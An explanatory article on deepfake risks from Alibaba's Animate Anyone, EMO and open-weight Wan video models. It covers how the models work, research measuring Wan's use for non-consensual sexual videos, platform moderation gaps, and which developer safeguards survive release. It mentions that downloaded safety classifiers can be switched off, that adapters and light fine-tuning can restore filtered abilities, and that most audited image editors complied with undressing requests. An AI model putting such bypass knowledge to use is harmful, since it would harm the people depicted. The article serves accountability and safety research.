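# Deepfake concerns about Alibaba's Animate Anyone, EMO and Wan video models

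## What could Animate Anyone and EMO do, and why did they cause alarm?

Animate Anyone and EMO are research systems that turn a single photograph of a person into a video of them. Both come from the Institute for Intelligent Computing at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company. Animate Anyone, presented in November 2023, makes the person dance or move as directed. EMO (short for Emote Portrait Alive) followed in February 2024 and makes the person talk or sing. Journalists and social media users soon worried that the systems would make it easy to fake footage of real people. A year after EMO, Alibaba released Wan 2.1, a more general video model that anyone can download.

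The demonstrations explain much of the reaction. On the project page for Alibaba's *Animate Anyone*, still pictures of people, cartoon characters and humanoid figures start to move. The page for Alibaba's *EMO* shows Leonardo DiCaprio rapping a cover of Eminem's "Godzilla" and Joaquin Phoenix's Joker speaking to audio from *The Dark Knight*, a film Phoenix was not in. It also shows Leslie Cheung, a Hong Kong star who died in 2003, singing an Eason Chan song in an AI-generated voice. Such clips are usually called deepfakes, meaning synthetic images, videos or recordings that show a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The term covers both harmless, openly labelled demos like these and non-consensual intimate imagery, which is sexual images or videos of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

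A company's control over how its model is used depends largely on who can run it. If the company keeps the model on its own computers and offers it as a hosted service, it can filter requests and results. Alibaba later offered EMO through an app. If the company instead releases open weights, the model's trained parameters, anyone can download, run and alter the model. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new material to change what it can produce. Fine-tuning can produce an adapter (often called a LoRA), a small add-on file that gives the model a new subject, style or ability. People publish and download models and adapters on platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

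### How Animate Anyone works

Both Alibaba teams started from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. It is a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn random noise step by step into an image or video that fits a given input. Training begins with a real image, which an encoder compresses into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent *z*. The training program adds random noise ε to the latent, and a network has to guess what that noise was. The training goal is to make this error small:

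$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *z_t* is the latent at noise level *t*, ε_θ is the network's guess at the noise, and *c* is the condition, normally a text prompt. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes the guessed noise a little at a time, and decodes the result into pixels. Most of the Alibaba researchers' additions concern the condition, which is a photograph plus either a dance routine or a sound recording instead of a text prompt.

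The user gives Animate Anyone one photograph and a sequence of stick-figure poses, which other software can extract from a video of somebody else moving. The program first rescales the stick figures to roughly the proportions of the person in the photograph.

The hard part is keeping the person looking the same. Earlier systems mostly encoded the photograph with CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. CLIP works on small images, 224 by 224 pixels, and preserves a picture's general content better than its details. *Animate Anyone* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead uses ReferenceNet, a near copy of the network that removes the noise, which processes the photograph once. At each matching layer, the program places the photograph's features beside those of the frame in progress and runs attention over both, which lets every point in one grid draw on any point in the other. It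 then keeps only the frame's half of the result. This way, the pattern on a dress can carry over even when the body has moved to another part of the picture.

Two smaller parts handle motion. A "pose guider" of four convolution layers converts each stick figure into a grid the size of the latent, and the program adds that grid to the noise before denoising starts. Temporal layers use attention to compare the same spot across frames, which keeps clothes and faces from flickering.

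Hu and colleagues trained the system on 5,000 clips of two to ten seconds each, less than 14 hours of footage in total. They write that they collected the clips from the internet but do not name the sites. They trained the system first on single frames, then on 24-frame sequences, updating only the temporal layers in the second stage. Training used four Nvidia A100 chips, a modest amount of hardware for a large company.

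Hu and colleagues compared Animate Anyone with its rivals using Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. On a set of fashion videos, the system scored 81.6, against 148.3 for the best earlier method. When the researchers replaced ReferenceNet with CLIP alone, the score rose to 208.5, so ReferenceNet accounts for much of the gain. On TikTok dance videos, the system scored 171.9, against 284.8 for the best competitor. However, that test set had only ten videos, and the system's lead was slight on a standard measure of single-frame quality (29.56 against 29.39).

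"Animate Anyone" acknowledges that hands often come out distorted or blurred. It also lists the photograph's single viewpoint as a source of instability, because the model has to invent whatever the camera did not capture. The video can therefore show made-up details of a real person's body.

### How EMO works

*EMO* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs a portrait and an audio file. It keeps the Stable Diffusion backbone and the idea of a ReferenceNet, whose features take the place of the text prompt. A pretrained speech model, wav2vec, converts the recording into features, and extra attention layers feed these into each frame. Every frame also gets the audio features of the two frames on each side, because people open their mouths and breathe in before they speak. The system produces 12 frames at a time and passes the last four on to the next batch, so a clip can run as long as the recording.

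Earlier talking-head programs often steered the face with a 3D model, which limited how expressive it could be. Tian and colleagues wanted the voice to drive the face directly, but the same sound fits many expressions, and with audio alone the face could warp or jitter. They added two deliberately weak controls, a box covering everywhere the face may go during the clip and a rough target for how fast the head turns. The system divides head speeds into buckets, and for a bucket with centre *c* and radius *r*, a head speed *w* becomes tanh(3(*w* − *c*)/*r*). The team added this speed control in a last round of training, with the audio layers frozen. When they trained both together, the voice had less control over the character's movements.

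The training data included about 250 hours of talking and singing from online platforms, plus two public research collections, HDTF and VFHQ. Tian and colleagues count more than 10,000 people in it. They write that they told the collectors to exclude personally identifiable information, although faces and voices can themselves identify people. They also report a total of 150 million images. In Language Log's *Emote Portrait Alive*, the linguist Mark Liberman calculated that 250 hours at 30 frames per second comes to only 27 million, and suggested that the public collections made up the rest. That would require VFHQ clips of about four minutes each, so the size of the training set remains unclear.

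To compare their system with older ones, the researchers held back a tenth of HDTF and trained only on public data. They also asked 20 volunteers to rate videos from 1 to 5.

| System | Video distance (FVD, lower is better) | Automatic lip-sync score (higher is better) | Viewers on lip sync | Viewers on vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | 67.66 | 3.89 | 4.17 | 4.38 |
| SadTalker | 214.98 | 4.82 | 3.38 | 2.34 |
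| Wav2Lip | 407.93 | 5.79 | 3.90 | 1.66 |
| DreamTalk | 619.05 | 3.43 | 4.05 | 3.22 |

EMO's clips were much closer to real video than the other programs' clips. Its lip sync is harder to judge because the automatic scores and the volunteers' ratings disagree. Wav2Lip is well ahead on the automatic score (real footage gets 7.3), but the volunteers preferred EMO and ranked DreamTalk second, although it came last on the automatic score. With 20 volunteers and a gap of 0.12 points, EMO's lead over DreamTalk on lip sync may be due to chance. Its lead on vividness is much larger and fits how the programs work, since Wav2Lip redraws only the mouth and leaves the head still.

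EMO was too slow for impersonating someone on a live video call. Tian and colleagues report that it took about 15 seconds to generate each batch of 12 frames. At an assumed 25 frames per second, a one-minute clip needs 125 batches, which would take a little over half an hour, or about 37 minutes at the 18 seconds per batch their supplement gives for an A100. That wait is not much of an obstacle for a person who wants one convincing clip.

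### The dispute over TikTok performers

Animate Anyone spread quickly online, where a common response was "RIP TikTokers". Some people doubted that it worked at all, according to Know Your Meme's *Animate Anyone AI*, and others worried about how people would use it. Creative Bloq's *This AI video generator could put TikTok influencers out of a job* mentioned concerns about privacy and copyright, though its writer was mostly excited.

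The harshest response came from the technology news site 404 Media, in *Alibaba's 'Animate Anyone' Is Trained on Scraped Videos of Famous TikTokers*. The site expected people to make non-consensual videos with the system, and called this the main use of deepfakes since they appeared six years earlier. It argued that the harm had already begun, because Alibaba's researchers had built the model on performers' work without asking them. Its reporters found Charli D'Amelio, Addison Rae and dozens of other well-known creators in the TikTok dataset, along with people who had hardly any followers.

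The headline goes further than the evidence. Hu and colleagues did train on the TikTok dataset, but only for the dance benchmark, where they used no other data so that the comparison with rival systems would be fair. They trained the general model, which can animate any character, on the separate set of 5,000 internet clips. Some of those clips may well have come from TikTok too, but the researchers never named their sources, so outsiders can neither confirm this nor rule it out. 404 Media also described three online personalities on the project page as examples "in training" the model, but a picture on a demo page shows only that the team animated it.

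404 Media called Alibaba's paper the "commercialization" of an academic dataset. The page for University of Minnesota's *Learning High Fidelity Depths of Dressed Humans by Watching Social Media Dance* (2021) describes more than 300 dance videos scraped from TikTok, limits them to research and bars their use in commercial software. Using the videos as a benchmark in a research paper seems to fit those terms, even when a company's staff wrote the paper, but putting a model trained on them into a product would not. The terms cover only what the university allows and are not evidence that any dancer agreed, so 404 Media's complaint about consent holds for the TikTok videos and very probably for the 5,000 unnamed clips as well.

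### EMO and the fear of impersonation

EMO shifted the worry from dancers to politicians. In *Alibaba's EMO AI creates realistic talking heads from just one image*, the AI news site The Decoder called the results "almost indistinguishable from the real thing". It pointed out that anyone who combined EMO with a voice-cloning tool could make a politician appear to say things they never said, and that 2024 was a US election year. EMO does not imitate voices. Liberman explained to a worried reader that a forger would need to find or synthesize the audio separately, but that the tools for doing so already existed. The new part, "if anything", was the quality of the lip-syncing and head movements.

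VentureBeat raised concerns about misinformation and impersonation without consent. It added that the researchers planned to explore ways of detecting synthetic video. The plans in Tian and colleagues' paper cover stray hands, unwanted subtitles and control over emotion, but not detection.

Others thought the alarm was overdone. Hackaday's *EMO* assumed that Alibaba had published its best cases, and still found big glitches in the Leslie Cheung clip, where the face did not match the singing. PetaPixel's *Alibaba’s New AI Video Generator EMO Makes Photos Talk and Sing* (2024) reported heavily softened skin and some jarring mouth movements, though it called the overall lip accuracy remarkable. Liberman objected more generally that nobody outside the team could know how many failed attempts it had thrown away.

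All of this was fair, and it means the demos are weak evidence of how well EMO worked on an ordinary photograph. It is less reassuring about deepfakes, because a forger can also throw away failed attempts and needs only one good one. A commenter under the Hackaday article pointed out that on a phone, after someone has re-uploaded the video to social media, the glitches look like ordinary compression.

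In early 2024 the danger was still hypothetical. 404 Media, Creative Bloq, The Decoder and VentureBeat all wrote about what people might do with the two systems, but none reported an abusive video made with either. They could hardly have found one, because Alibaba had withheld the code that outsiders needed to run the systems. Similar tools were already available, however. The Decoder's *MagicAnimate & Animate Anyone* covered Alibaba's system alongside a close rival from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the rival's code was already public. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 as an open model in February 2025, and hobbyists began making pornography with it about 24 hours later, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*.

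## What happened after Alibaba released the Wan models openly?

Alibaba had withheld the code for Animate Anyone and EMO, but on February 25, 2025 it released Wan 2.1's weights and the code for running them. In its announcement the next day, Alibaba (2025) listed four models that anyone could download from Hugging Face or from ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-hosting platform.

| Model | Parameters | What the user supplies | Resolution |
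|---|---|---|---|
| T2V-14B | 14 billion | Text | 480p or 720p |
| T2V-1.3B | 1.3 billion | Text | 480p |
| I2V-14B-720P | 14 billion | An image and text | 720p |
| I2V-14B-480P | 14 billion | An image and text | 480p |

Wan is a diffusion model like its predecessors, but on a much larger scale. *Wan* (Alibaba's Wan Team, 2025) describes a training set of billions of images and videos, while the general version of Animate Anyone was trained on 5,000 clips. Wan's attention layers also work across space and time together, whereas the temporal layers in Animate Anyone compared the same spot from frame to frame.

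The two image-to-video models matter most for deepfakes because they need only one photograph and a short description of what should happen, without a dance routine or a recording.

Alibaba made the hardware requirements sound lower than they were. It said the small model could produce a five-second clip on a standard laptop in around four minutes, but the official model card, Wan (2025), gives that time for an RTX 4090, a top-end gaming graphics card. The small model fits into 8.19 GB of graphics memory, which many home computers have, but it accepts only text. Animating a photograph required one of the 14-billion-parameter models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) states that Wan 2.1 needs 24 GB of memory and that many users do not have that much.

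Alibaba released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, including for profit. Under the model card's terms, users are "fully accountable" for what they do and must not share content that breaks the law or harms people. Alibaba said open access would help more businesses make video cheaply, and the Wan Team hoped to give academics a strong model. A fifth Wan 2.1 model followed in April. Alibaba later released weights for Wan 2.2 under the same licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Wan*.

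### The first 24 hours

Within a day of the release, 404 Media found that hobbyists who make AI pornography had shared dozens of short explicit clips generated with Wan 2.1. It also found that members of a different community, which trades non-consensual intimate imagery, were comparing the model favourably with HunyuanVideo, an open video model that the Chinese company Tencent had released in December. One member wrote that somebody had already made a first adapter for Wan, for a sex act.

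The site saw the hobbyists' clips, but in the second community it saw only enthusiasm, which is a reason to expect abuse but doesn't show that any occurred. The adapter is more telling, because Alibaba says it filtered explicit material out of Wan's training data, and within a day someone outside the company was reportedly adding such material back.

### How a model reaches the person who misuses it

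Hugging Face and ModelScope distributed the files for Alibaba's Wan models. Within a week of Wan 2.1's release, other developers had built it into two widely used software packages for running image and video models, which spared users much of the setup. Easier access helps everyone who uses the models, including advertisers and film students.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that people can fine-tune a general model by training an adapter from a few images on a home computer. Demand for adapters was strong before Alibaba released Wan 2.1. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer studied 4,847 paid requests that Civitai users posted between October 2023 and January 2025, of which 2,984 were for adapters. About 48% of all requests were for explicit material, as were 69% of video requests. Only 323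 requests asked for a real person's likeness. Of these, 289 targeted women and 24 were explicit. The data stop less than four weeks before Wan 2.1's release, so they describe the market it entered and are not evidence about Wan.

Apps let people use these models without doing any technical work. 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos* described a bot built on a newly released open video model. The bot had gained 115,016 users in a few weeks, and Telegram removed it only after the article appeared. No public evidence connects the bot to Wan.

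Other users get someone else to make the video. Cui and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, followed an anonymous message board for 41 days in early 2026. They found 16,876 requests for sexual imagery of particular people, and about 23% of them received a matching reply. Sixty-one regular producers who posted under a consistent name accounted for a fifth of all the material, and one of them posted 780 items. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice to others.

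404 Media reported in *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* that most of the non-consensual videos it examined came from hosted services run by well-funded companies, where a user needed only a photograph and a line of text. The free, open-weight tools took more skill, but a large community of hobbyists wrote guides and made add-ons for them. On the message board a year or so later, the balance between hosted services and open-weight tools looked very different.

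### How much of the explicit material comes from Wan?

In November 2025, researchers tried to measure which open video models people use for explicit content. They compared ten model families: Wan 2.x, HunyuanVideo, Stable Video Diffusion, LTX-Video, CogVideoX, Mochi 1, Cosmos, SeedVR2, AnimateDiff-Lightning and Stable Virtual Camera. They searched for each name in three general and three explicit Reddit forums, all with more than 100,000 members. They also searched for models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models, with and without the explicit-content filter, and counted the difference as explicit results. For videos on Civitai, they combined each model's filter with a few explicit search terms.

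The team then calculated each family's share of the hits for all ten. Dividing a family's share of explicit results by its share of other results gives a ratio. A ratio above 1 means the family appears more often in explicit material than its general popularity would predict.

| Where the team searched | Wan's share of explicit results | Wan's share of other results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 40.08% | 15.79% | 2.54 |
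| Models on Civitai and the archive | 61.96% | 41.20% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94.08% | 90.62% | 1.04 |

Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit video results on Civitai and 91% of the ordinary ones, so most of its dominance in explicit results reflects the fact that people there used Wan for nearly everything. Because Wan already had 90.62% of the ordinary results, the ratio of its explicit share to its ordinary share could not have exceeded 1.10, even if every explicit video had come from it. The nine rivals' combined share was noticeably lower among explicit results (5.92%) than among ordinary ones (9.38%).

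The Reddit figures are the strongest sign that people favour Wan for explicit content specifically, but they are also the messiest. A footnote comparing models on Reddit gives Wan a ratio of 1.39 instead of 2.54, still well above the 0.58 for Grok Imagine, a hosted generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. One of the search terms was "Wan", which could also match posts about Obi-Wan Kenobi.

A larger problem is that the team counted explicit content rather than non-consensual content. Searching for non-consensual content raises legal and ethical difficulties, so the researchers assumed that the amounts of both rise and fall together. That assumption is plausible for comparing models, but the counts can't be used to estimate how many people were harmed, since a hundred search hits could concern a hundred real women, one, or none. The sites are also in English, so the counts leave out Chinese,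 Korean and Russian platforms.

### Evidence of videos of real people

Cui and colleagues studied a board that exists largely for requests about particular people, so their evidence is much closer to the harm itself. They collected 8,203 videos and 15,902 images between January 27 and March 8, 2026. To identify the model behind each video, they ran a commercial detector on five random frames and used the majority result. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos, or about 5,450, to Wan. HunyuanVideo was second with 7.3%.

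This is the most direct evidence that people use Wan to make sexual videos of others without their consent, and the lead on this board is large enough that moderate errors would not change the order. The attribution's accuracy is hard to judge because Cui and colleagues chose the detector based on earlier research showing it was good at telling AI images from real ones, and telling Wan from HunyuanVideo in a still frame is a different task. The videos are also attributed to a model family, not a version, so the result cannot show how many came from the files Alibaba released in February 2025.

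The researchers checked 200 of the 8,203 videos and found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, then treated all 8,203 as non-consensual imagery of real people. Given the board's purpose, that is probably right for most of them, but some may show invented people. The study also covered only one board over 41 days. It did not include paid "undressing" services or private groups, where other models may dominate.

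The targets have changed too. About 60% of the videos showed people who were not celebrities, and Wan was used for 70.7% of those, compared with 61.0% of the celebrity videos. The classifier that sorted people into the two groups was right on 88 of 100 test images, so the split is approximate. Three quarters of the requests were also for people who were not famous. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the number of photographs the software needs. Earlier tools required an adapter for each person, trained on perhaps 20 clear photographs, and few private individuals have that many online, whereas an image-to-video model needs only one. The researchers also found that, unlike the videos, the adapters shared on the board for making explicit images of specific people were almost all of female celebrities.

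One of the guides that board members linked to was a Wan 2.1 tutorial with no sexual purpose. Much of it was about speeding up generation, and its methods cut the time to make a clip on home hardware from 50 minutes to five. This lowered the hardware barrier that had existed at release, without Alibaba doing anything further.

There is no comparable evidence linking Wan to child abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, counted 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Wan 2.1 came out in early 2025, but so did other capable video generators. The foundation's totals are not broken down by model, so Wan's part in the increase is unknown.

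### What the hosting platforms did

Civitai was the first to act, banning paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. Civitai also used a notice to mark requests involving a real person's likeness, but it was missing from 10 of the 24 explicit ones. In May 2025, about three months after the Wan release, Civitai extended the ban to models and adapters across the site. Payment processors had pressured the company, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

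The same article reported that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. These were image models, not versions of Wan, but adapters for Wan are shared on the same sites. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found at least one video model, made to reproduce a young actress, among the uploads in July 2025. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. After Transformer sent it a list of links, it removed some of the models but left others up, including the video model, and the most prolific uploaders kept their accounts. The company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules and asked people to report it.

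People can often still download a model after a platform deletes it. Cui and colleagues looked at 1,451 explicit models linked on the message board. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, and almost all the models there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original platform had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, yet they were still available to download. Cui and colleagues conclude that platforms should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. A ban still has some effect, because casual users who find nothing on Civitai may not look for an archive, but nobody has measured how many people give up.

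Hugging Face also runs models for its users through browser-based demos called Spaces, so it could filter what users submit and what the models produce. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these demos for the watchdog AI Forensics in June 2026. They took up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

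Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested whether the models themselves would refuse harmful requests, which would make missing filters matter less. They gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress them. Seven of the nine models complied. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not name the models in their report, so it is unclear whether any were Alibaba's. All nine were image editors, so the test did not cover Wan's video models.

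To see what people ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or sexualize the person in the uploaded picture, nearly always a woman. Among the sexual requests, 6.7%, or about 50, targeted a minor. Less than 4% of all requests targeted recognizable people, whereas about a quarter of those on the message board targeted celebrities. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the other people pictured were real.

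They call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That seems too confident. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count separately. People whom stricter services have turned away may also be more likely to try an unfamiliar Space. The figure is good evidence that such requests are common on unfiltered image editors, but weaker evidence of their share across Hugging Face.

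The AI Forensics audit drew political attention within two days of its publication. On July 30, a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what, if anything, Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children from exploitation. On August 5, AI Forensics added an update to the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), saying it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery and had used it to find Spaces that could.

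Adapters are harder to check than Spaces. Platforms mostly rely on the uploader's description, tags, user complaints and sample output, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026). An uploader can avoid attention by writing a bland description. Generating test images is no real solution for the worst material, and *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which lists Wan among the open models that people can cheaply specialize, notes that the work is distressing for reviewers. Both papers propose inspecting the adapter file itself. An adapter consists of changes to a model's weights, and the strongest patterns in those changes carry traces of the training material. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* reports identifying an adapter's subject this way without generating any images, and partly succeeding even when the maker had hidden the adapter's purpose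 behind a trigger. That work covers adapters for image models, so a platform would still have to find out whether the method works on video models such as Wan.

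## What safeguards has Alibaba described, and would stronger ones work?

Hosting platforms can only act on what people upload. Before that, the developer decides what a model learns and whether to release its weights. Since 2023, Alibaba has released weights much more freely but has said little about safeguards.

### Animate Anyone's missing code

When clips from Animate Anyone spread in December 2023, its developers had published a paper and demos but no code. In *'Animate Anyone' heralds the approach of full-motion deepfakes* (2023), the TechCrunch writer Devin Coldewey reported a notice they had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It said that they could not give a date but that their intention to release a demo and the source code was "firm". Coldewey was glad of the delay. In the notice, which Know Your Meme reproduced, the developers explained that they wanted the code to be robust,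 a reason unrelated to misuse.

The release seems never to have happened. GitHub normally labels a repository with its main programming language. In an April 2026 copy of the team's GitHub page (HumanAIGC), another project had such a label but Animate Anyone and EMO did not, which suggests that neither repository holds any code. The Animate Anyone page now directs visitors to a later model, Wan-Animate, described as "our open-source work", according to a copy on RepoMind, a site that summarizes repositories.

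Outsiders had rebuilt the system long before that. Within about a year of the paper, the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads had published a reproduction with a browser demo and training code, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Withholding the code delayed copies by about a year at most, because the paper described the method well enough for others to reproduce it.

### EMO without custom audio

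VentureBeat reported a plan to detect synthetic video, but the plan does not appear in the EMO paper or on its project page. The researchers may have told the reporter about it directly.

In April 2024 Alibaba Cloud added EMO to its Tongyi Qianwen app. Users could upload a portrait and choose from more than 80 templates, including hit songs, but could not supply their own audio, according to the technology news site TechNode.

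That limit addresses the harm that worried people most in early 2024. Because users can't choose the words, they can't make a politician announce a withdrawal from an election, and a cloned voice is no use to them. The limit gives much less protection to the person in the photograph. TechNode mentions no check on whose portrait a user uploads, so someone could presumably make a classmate or a dead relative sing a pop song without anybody's consent. Some of these clips would be humiliating, though most would be silly.

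Alibaba may not have meant the limit as a safeguard. TechNode wrote that the app did not "currently" support custom audio. Alibaba Cloud also expected people to use the technology for digital humans and virtual companions, which would need to say new things. Still, because EMO ran as a hosted service, the company could have kept the limit for as long as it liked.

### One sentence about Wan's training data

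With Wan 2.1, Alibaba gave up that kind of control and relied mainly on filtering the training data. The technical report, *Wan*, describes the safety filter in one sentence. An internal safety model scored all the training data, and the team used the scores to "systematically evaluate and filter inappropriate content". The report lists this filter among routine checks for blur, watermarks, black borders and overexposure. Together these checks removed about half of the initial dataset, but the team does not say how much of the removed material was sexual, what threshold it used or how often the safety model was wrong.

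In its page on *Wan*, the European Open Source AI Index reports finding no explicit description of the data sources for Wan 2.2 and no training code in the model's repository. So although anyone can alter the model, nobody outside Alibaba can rerun the filter or inspect what it let through.

The model card for a later version, Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-Animate-14B* (2025), repeats Alibaba's general ban on sharing illegal or harmful content but does not mention sexual imagery or consent. It refers readers to the Apache 2.0 licence for a complete list of restrictions, though that licence does not limit what people make with the software. Alibaba also cannot take the files back from someone who breaks the terms.

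*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often open video models turn up in explicit search results, also compared what the ten developers had disclosed, looking for five measures.

| Measure | Wan | Models with any mention, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | One sentence | 2 |
| Suppressing the ability after training, or making the model resist tampering | None | 0 |
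| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | None | 2 |
| Releasing in stages | None | 0 |
| Naming non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence | None | 5 |

Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers for details. Alibaba did not answer, and only the developers of CogVideoX replied, briefly. The researchers read only English documents, so they may have missed information Alibaba published in Chinese. Alibaba could also have tested its models without disclosing it.

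The table is better evidence of how little developers disclose than of which measures work. Stability AI's licence for Stable Video Diffusion has two sections prohibiting non-consensual intimate imagery, yet the model had the largest share of explicit Reddit results, 45.51%. Mochi 1's developers mentioned none of the five measures, and their model had 0.23%. People seem to choose a model for what it can make, with little regard for its licence.

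### The old abilities become downloadable

Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.2 in July 2025 and of two specialized versions soon after. The first, released on August 26, was Wan2.2-S2V, which like EMO generates video from a recording. Ten days later the developers added speech synthesis, so users could type the words instead of finding a recording. Wan2.2-S2V had no equivalent of the restriction in the Tongyi Qianwen app.

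The second, Wan2.2-Animate, followed on September 19. It does what Animate Anyone did, but with better quality and a more consistent likeness, according to TechNode's *Alibaba open sources Wan2.2-Animate for motion generation* (2025). It can also replace a person in an existing video with the person in the photograph. *Wan-Animate* (2025), by Alibaba's HumanAIGC team, explains that the program cuts the original person out of each frame, generates the new one in the gap and uses an adapter to match the lighting. Such a video may be more useful to a forger than a dance clip because the real footage supplies a believable setting.

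Alibaba described the release as a way to cut production costs in film, games and advertising. Shao wrote on Alizila, the company's news site, that the whole Wan series had been downloaded more than 30 million times. That figure doesn't measure how many people use the models, since one person may download several versions.

On August 7, 2026, Alibaba released Wan-Animate-2, a project led by Li Hu, the first author of Animate Anyone. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops the stick figures and feeds the driving video straight into the model. In the developers' own blind user study, viewers preferred the new model to the previous version in over 70% of comparisons and to ByteDance's Dreamina in most. They rated it about level with Kling-MotionControl, from the video company Kuaishou. Both rivals are closed commercial products. The developers do not state how many people took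 part in the study.

Speed matters as much as quality, because EMO was too slow for live impersonation. A variant called Wan-Animate-2-Lite produces 24 frames per second at 400 by 720 pixels, fast enough for a live stream. It needs four graphics processors and handles the driving video in blocks of eight frames, which delays the output by at least a third of a second. The release notes from Wang and colleagues list weights for the base model and a faster ten-step version, but not for Lite.

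Wang and colleagues do not discuss misuse, consent or watermarks in the paper. They describe filtering out training clips with blur, jerky motion or characters whose appearance drifts, but do not mention filtering out sexual content. The model card names the Apache licence and omits even the short usage terms that came with Wan2.2-Animate.

Alibaba may be less open with its newest general models. Open Source For You's *Alibaba Open Sources Wan-Animate-2* (2026) mentions that the company had released Wan 3.0 earlier that August, but doesn't say whether people can download it. The files for Wan-Animate-2 carry the name Wan2.2, so the team apparently built it on a year-old base model. One possible reason is that Alibaba had not openly released the versions in between, but the file name alone doesn't prove this.

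### Which safeguards survive a download?

A filter that checks requests or finished videos works on a hosted service because the user can't access it. When a model's weights are open, the filter runs on the user's own computer. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a classifier that blocked explicit pictures, but people who had downloaded the system could switch the classifier off. Kamachee and colleagues therefore concentrate on safeguards that are part of the model or that come before its release.

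The most familiar safeguard is to leave sexual content out of the training data. A model trained on very little of it has to be fine-tuned to produce it, which takes material, time and some skill. But once one person has done this and published an adapter, everyone else can download it, as reportedly began to happen with Wan within a day.

Kamachee and colleagues infer from Wan's popularity for explicit content that Alibaba's filter was not a strong safeguard. They may be right, but Wan could also have become popular for this if the filter had worked well and adapters had undone its effect. Testing the original model without adapters would help show which happened. Testing how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability to generate explicit content would be even more useful, but none of the ten developers reported running that test.

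Unlearning is a second safeguard, in which the developer trains the model again after the main training to suppress what it has learned about sexual imagery. With most current methods, clever wording or a little fine-tuning can bring the ability back. Newer methods are designed to make relearning harder. Kamachee and colleagues cite one from 2025 that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit material and still let the model learn from harmless images. This would deter a casual user, but a determined one could keep training. Researchers have done most of this work on image models. Methods for video exist, but nobody has shown that they would stop people who make adapters for a model as capable as Wan.

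Staged release delays publication of the weights but does not itself change the model. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, perhaps with fine-tuning under supervision, and studies what people try to do with it. If many users try to undress people in photographs, the developer can apply unlearning while it still controls the weights. This takes time and computing power, which Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge may be a burden for academics and small firms. Alibaba already runs a cloud business and a consumer app, so it could do this more easily than most.

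### What happened when Stability AI filtered its data

The best real-world test of data filtering comes from image models. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web data that included pornography. It used an automatic filter to remove adult content for version 2.0, in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues believe the company resumed training on such content for SDXL in July 2023, although Stability AI did not say so. They counted the fine-tuned models on Civitai for each version. The last column below is their counts divided by their ratios.

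| Version | Explicit-tagged models | Explicit models per ordinary model | Ordinary models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Version 2.x has about 200 times fewer explicit models than version 1.x, but it also has about 80 times fewer ordinary ones, because few people adopted it. If its users had made explicit models at the same rate as users of 1.x, there would be about 455 of them instead of 186. By that estimate, filtering removed a little more than half, which is still worthwhile.

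That estimate may be too low, since the filter could have made the model unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make explicit content. Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, so the filter was probably not the only cause. The true effect lies somewhere between the two figures, and we can't narrow that range much using the counts.

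A bigger gap in the evidence is that the counts cover what people did with each version, not the total amount of abuse, which is what matters to victims. Version 1.x stayed online when 2.0 came out, so people who wanted explicit images could keep using it. Filtering clearly made 2.0 less attractive for this purpose, but nobody has shown that it reduced the number of people abused.

### Is it too late?

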